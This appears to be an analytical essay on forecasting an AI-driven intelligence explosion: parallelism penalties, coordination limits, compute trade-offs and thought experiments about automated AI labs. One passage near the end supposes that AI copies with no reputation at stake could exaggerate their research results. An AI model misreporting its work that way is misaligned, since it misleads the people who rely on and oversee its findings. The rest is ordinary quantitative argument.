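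The table shows what happens if the copies have a λ of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The last column shows the result if people have the same λ as the copies, so that r stays at 1.2.

| λ for copies | Initial speed-up | r | Months until software is 1,000 times better | Months if r stays at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

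At the old pace, the same improvement would take 30 months. Even the laboratory with a λ of 0.3, where progress slows after every doubling, needs only half that time. The outcome the modellers call "fizzle" can therefore include a very fast first year.

The initial jump accounts for most of the difference between the rows for the first thousandfold improvement, but the trend matters more later. The second thousandfold improvement takes another 30 months with a λ of 0.3 and one month with a λ of 0.7. With 0.7, the equation would give infinitely good software after four months in total, so it must stop applying before then.

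A small change in λ can also change the estimated chance of an explosion. The August paper gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which implies about a 58% chance that r exceeds 1. Multiplying the whole range by the copies' λ divided by 0.6 makes that chance 27% for a λ of 0.3, 50% for 0.5 and 65% for 0.7. These three values of λ lie roughly within the uncertainty of the small-team experiments, so those experiments are not yet precise enough to show whether r is more likely to be above or below 1.

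### What the models forecast

Davidson and Houlden's simulations add a limit to how good software can get, somewhere between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. r falls steadily with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the limit, and progress slows from there on. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten.

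The simulations take the initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, mainly from surveys of researchers and other estimates rather than calculating it from λ. A simple formula containing λ is only one of several checks on that range. A second input combines λ with the exponent for labour and determines how gradually the pace changes. Someone who concludes from experiments that copies coordinate badly would have to lower the initial speed-up, this second input and r, since all three depend on the same penalty.

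Other models include more than one feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects several research sectors, so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In the model, higher economic output also funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years.

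The additional loops make this forecast less dependent on λ in software research. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, better AI can raise output, which pays for larger training runs, which produce better AI. This loop needs no additional researchers, so a parallelism penalty does not weaken it. Growth can accelerate if the loops are strong enough together, even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, so these loops offer less support for an explosion within months.

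Cunningham and colleagues also assess whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They put the returns to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Under this assumption, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, although they think this figure has been rising.

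The 15% threshold also depends on the human λ. If extra effort from copies had half the effect that extra effort had in the past data, the returns to research would be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to about 31%. Cunningham and colleagues do not require λ and β to stay constant. Their condition describes the strength of the loop at one moment, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating when some input runs short.

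### Trammell's limit on useful effort

Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent can hold without limit, so he caps research input at the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. If a laboratory has ten million copies but can usefully coordinate only one million, the other nine million add nothing.

Even with more chips, the laboratory could not escape the limit by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion weights of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. With today's technology, a device that could store them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

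The limit can rise as tools improve, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the limit never holds research back and the standard result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

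The boundaries between the cases depend on r. With an r of 1.2, useful research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 78%, per doubling of software to keep the growth rate constant. The number of copies rises by 100%, so the second case requires the limit to rise by between 78% and 100% per doubling, which is a narrow range. If r were 3, an increase of only 26% would keep growth constant, and an explosion could continue even if coordination improved much more slowly. If the limit rose more slowly than the third case requires, progress would slow.

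If software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, neither model predicts an explosion on fixed inputs. If it has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but Trammell's model leaves the question open. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, research has rarely reached the limit set by coordination, and past data contain little information about it.

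Trammell concedes that replacing human researchers with AI could immediately raise the limit a great deal, since copies may be much easier to coordinate. He still expects automation to accelerate research greatly, and probably to cause a technological explosion. The disagreement is mainly about how long the acceleration will last and how well anyone can forecast its timing.

A large one-time gain in coordination might not last long in an explosion. Suppose a laboratory starts with 100,000 copies and its tools can coordinate ten million. Software has to double six to seven times before the number of copies reaches the limit. With the August paper's median initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days, so the laboratory would reach the limit in about ten weeks. The standard model would be a good guide until then, but afterwards progress would depend on how fast the limit rises.

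Trammell's rule probably makes the transition too abrupt. λ would more likely decline gradually as a real laboratory adds copies, with some projects reaching their limit long before others. His robot factory example shows that a limit exists, but not whether the limit for AI research is ten thousand copies or ten billion. If it is high enough, software may approach its own limits first, and the coordination limit will then hardly matter.

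### Better coordination as a product of research

The strongest reason to expect the limit to rise quickly is that coordination tools are software, which the copies can improve. Davidson and Houlden already include this among the possible gains. They suggest that copies could exchange internal representations instead of text, and that better coordination might make large teams 3 to 10 times as effective. But they are estimating how much better a team could perform, while Trammell's limit is on how many members it could use. He also notes that finding better ways to coordinate research is itself research, so the same limit applies.

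*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises another difficulty with unlimited returns to numbers.

This 2026 paper points out that, under the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. With a λ of 0.5, for example, 10,000 students are equivalent to one student working 100 times as fast. That student might still never have Radford's best ideas. The paper therefore distinguishes efficiency, which provides more AI labour from the same chips, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

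Trammell mentions that each copy could develop better "research taste", a term from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by the group behind *AI 2027*. A copy that chooses better experiments makes more progress without increasing the number of copies to coordinate. Some growth models suggest that progress would also be considerably faster because AI researchers won't leave to found competing companies. A forecast that counts only copies could therefore be too low, even if Trammell is right about the limit on numbers.

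### The time each round takes

Ord objects that the growth equation treats improvement as continuous, when copies have to design, train and test a better model before it can help with the next one. If each round of this work takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so software cannot become infinitely good in finite time. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. If the rounds then stopped getting shorter and each improved software by the same percentage, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate.

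Forethought had considered part of this problem. The March paper argues that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models larger. The August paper tests a version in which training time must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. The probability of compressing at least three years of progress into one barely changes, from 56% to 57%.

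That version assumes that training can keep getting shorter, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum. His objection rules out a literal singularity, though he doubts that anyone in the field expects one. Researchers in the field forecast a few years of progress in a single year, which would be possible with a minimum of a few days per round but not with a minimum of several months. Additional copies could shorten the minimum only by finding faster ways to train and test models.

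## The argument from many copies to faster research

Growth models express the benefit of extra copies as an exponent. Behind the exponent is an argument with five premises:

1. A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on one problem.
2. Each copy does useful research. Agents do well at engineering and at problems with a score to improve, but badly at open-ended research.
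3. The copies can divide the research among themselves. Formal proofs divide very well, and chains of dependent experiments hardly at all.
4. The copies can recombine their results. Theorems combine reliably, but teams lose or misread many experimental findings.
5. Nothing else holds research back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

If all five premises are true, a thousand copies make research a thousand times as fast. If one of them is only partly true, the copies may still speed up research, but by less.

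### Copies and experiments compete for chips

Forethought names two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone: the fixed amount of computing power for experiments and the time needed to train each new model. Running more copies can make the first obstacle worse, because the chips that run copies could run experiments instead.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research computing power that goes to running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so it started at 1% or less. Udinmwen reports agent use of up to $23,000 a day for one researcher, enough to rent about 480 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour each. The agents probably use fewer GPUs than that, because public prices for AI models cover more than hardware.

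Those chips would otherwise be used for other work, so running another copy on one probably displaces an experiment. In August 2026, new security rules led OpenAI to cut the chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity in the same week.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

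(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Suppose copies do all the labour, coordinate perfectly and share a fixed number of chips with the experiments. The table compares each split of the chips to a baseline laboratory that uses 1% of them to run copies.

| Share of chips running copies | Number of copies | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 4.7 |
| 55% | 55 | 6.4 |
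| 80% | 80 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.6 |

Progress is fastest when 55% of the chips run copies. Beyond that point, each additional copy slows research, even though the copies don't interfere with one another. With a λ of 0.5, the best share falls to 38%, because each extra copy adds less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the choice of share to future research and models only the chips that run AI researchers.

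The equation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for running fewer experiments, for instance by designing each one better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift between labour and compute when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, growing labour can keep accelerating research on a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually limit research, however many copies there are.

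Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power directly. It was about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, which means extra researchers would add nothing without more such experiments. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper, while the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive.

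Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power and assumed that it was always a third of training computing power. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate with a very different ratio, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They propose an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, and suggest using AI labour to make it cheaper.

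Anthropic's recent acceleration shows why the two inputs are hard to separate. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. But Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive, and that AI's share falls below half once this increase is counted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to AI rather than extra computing power. If Tadepalli is right about the cause of the acceleration, a laboratory that added copies but no chips should expect a smaller gain than Anthropic's.

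### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three companies that have the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100 GPU, but different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | mixed, with some of the best | all among the world's best |
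| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after automating its research with 200,000 AI copies that work 50 times as fast as people, so each copy gets 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of a year. Since AutomatedCorp gains at least as much labour as SlowCorp loses, he expects AutomatedCorp to be at least roughly ten times as productive as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Someone who thinks chips are the only real limit would have to believe SlowCorp could nearly keep up with NormalCorp.

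Most of this speed-up does not depend on the number of copies. The comparison allows for a severe parallelism penalty, with a λ of about 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000 researchers, so fifty times as many researchers count as only 3.2 times as much labour. The additional time counts in full, which brings the total to about 160 times as much labour. If that increase alone produced a 20-fold speed-up, with no benefit from greater ability, the exponent on labour would be 0.59. At that exponent, AutomatedCorp would still be ten times as fast as NormalCorp if its extra 196,000 researchers contributed nothing.

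One reader objected in the comments that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. If a single group would find one insight in that time, that corresponds to a λ of 0.43. Someone replied that even at 0.4, fifty times as many workers would make research nearly five times as fast, and that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster and more capable. This addresses the objection about numbers, but the thought experiment assumes that developers have already overcome the copies' lack of diversity. If they haven't, faster copies may just reach the same 20 insights sooner.

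Another objection is that today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 GPUs for each employee, and nobody knows how to use that many well. If companies had always had this ratio, they would have automated more of the choice of settings and would train models in a day. SlowCorp therefore struggles partly because the change is sudden, and AutomatedCorp would not gain a matching advantage from the opposite change. This objection weakens the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, but it doesn't show that more labour would be of little use.

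Other commenters thought experiments near the size of the largest models were the real shortage. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model, trained with perhaps a thousandth of the computing power, and run many experiments close to that scale. This would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress. A company working 20 times as fast could make that up in about eleven weeks, provided that experiments at the smaller scale keep producing useful ideas. But many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and some abilities may not appear in small models at all.

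### A thousand copies or a hundred faster ones

The thought experiment changes speed and numbers together, but comparing them separately shows why a developer might prefer fewer, faster copies. With a λ of 0.5, 1,000 copies at normal speed achieve as much as one copy working about 32 times as fast (√1,000). A hundred copies at ten times normal speed achieve as much as one copy working 100 times as fast (10 × √100). Both teams produce the same number of tokens per hour, but the smaller one makes about three times as much progress.

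Running a model faster usually reduces the number of tokens each chip produces. But under the same assumptions, ten copies at ten times the speed would match the thousand slower ones, so the developer could lose up to 90% of its tokens without slowing its research.

This assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. Suppose instead that each step takes a normal copy an hour of thought and an hour of waiting for an experiment. A copy that thinks ten times as fast completes the step in 66 minutes instead of 120, so it works only 1.8 times as fast. A hundred of these copies are then worth 18 normal copies working alone, while the thousand normal copies are worth 32. The thousand therefore do better if there are enough chips for all their experiments. The faster team does better only if thinking takes at least about three quarters of a normal copy's time.

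Waiting would become a serious problem for the copies in AutomatedCorp, because training runs do not speed up with the researchers. At 50 times human speed, a one-week run would seem to last nearly a year. The copies could use the time to analyse earlier results or plan several experiments in advance. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this difference in speed.

### Would copies coordinate better than people?

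Copies start with identical weights and background information, and they have no rival employers to leave for or careers to protect. One reply in the discussion of the three companies adds that AI researchers could reproduce one another's work more easily and would be more willing to experiment with their own methods. For example, a developer could restart the same project from the same point under ten forms of organisation and keep the best, which no company can do with its staff.

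Training may further improve coordination. In 2025, teams of agents mostly followed instructions written by people, and those for Anthropic's research system specified how many subagents to use. Epoch AI predicted that developers would replace such instructions with training. It compared them to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users added to prompts until better training made it unnecessary. An agent trained in a team could learn by trial and error when to divide a task, how many helpers to start and how to handle conflicts.

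Developers have begun to do this, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, and some now offer teams of agents as a standard feature. GPT-5.6 has a setting called "ultra" that runs four agents by default. OpenAI reports that this setting raised the success rate on a test of command-line tasks from 88.8% to 91.9%, and that parallel agents produced better results in less time on all three of its tests. By contrast, centralised teams in the Google and MIT experiment did worse than a single agent on such tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and test conditions differ, and the newer teams used more tokens than a single agent.

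Training teams of agents for long research projects will probably be harder than training them for short tasks. A developer can run a short task thousands of times and reward the teams that succeed, but a thousand agents working for a week produce one result at great expense. Training also cannot remove the need for shared context. Epoch AI believes most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little of it, but acknowledges that the proportion is unknown.

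The argument against copies is more about their judgement than about communication between them. Copies tend to choose the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them is weak evidence. They also lack individual reputations. A scientist who exaggerates a result loses credibility, which encourages care and helps colleagues decide whose reports to check. A new copy has no track record to check, and one that will stop running tomorrow has little to lose by exaggerating.

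Developers can partly replace reputation with measurement. They could test thousands of copies on problems with known answers and learn the model's error rate more precisely than anyone knows a colleague's. But that rate would be the same for every copy, so it would not show which of a thousand reports are false. Keeping a record for each long-running agent would help, provided the team has an independent way to check the agent's work.

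Copies may therefore coordinate better than people on engineering, where tests can settle disagreements, and worse on deciding what to investigate. Forecasters should avoid counting the advantages twice, because Greenblatt's assumed 50-fold speed already includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination.

### What survives of a thousandfold speed-up

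Suppose a laboratory replaces each researcher with 1,000 AI copies of the same ability and speed. Each objection, applied in turn, weakens the conclusion further. The figures use a λ of 0.5 and Greenblatt's exponents, with an exponent of 0.55 applied to labour after the parallelism penalty.

| Objection | Weaker conclusion | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Research speeds up in proportion to the number of copies | 1,000 |
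| Copies duplicate work and lose information | Research speeds up much less than in proportion | 32 |
| Experiments do not become more plentiful | Better use of the same experiments still speeds up research | 6.7 |
| Copies take a fifth of the chips from experiments | The laboratory gains as long as it limits the number of copies | 6.0 |
| People still have to do a quarter of the work | Research speeds up until people become the bottleneck | 2.7 |

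The quarter in the last row is an assumption, but some human work is likely to remain for a while. OpenAI found that very little of its agents' output between January and August 2026 was high-level planning. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become important bottlenecks.

If labour cannot replace near-frontier experiments at all, the speed-up could be smaller than any of these figures. If the exponents are about right, automating the last quarter of the work would help more at the end of the series than enlarging the team. It would raise the speed-up from 2.7 to 6.0, while ten times as many copies on the same share of the chips would raise it to 3.2.
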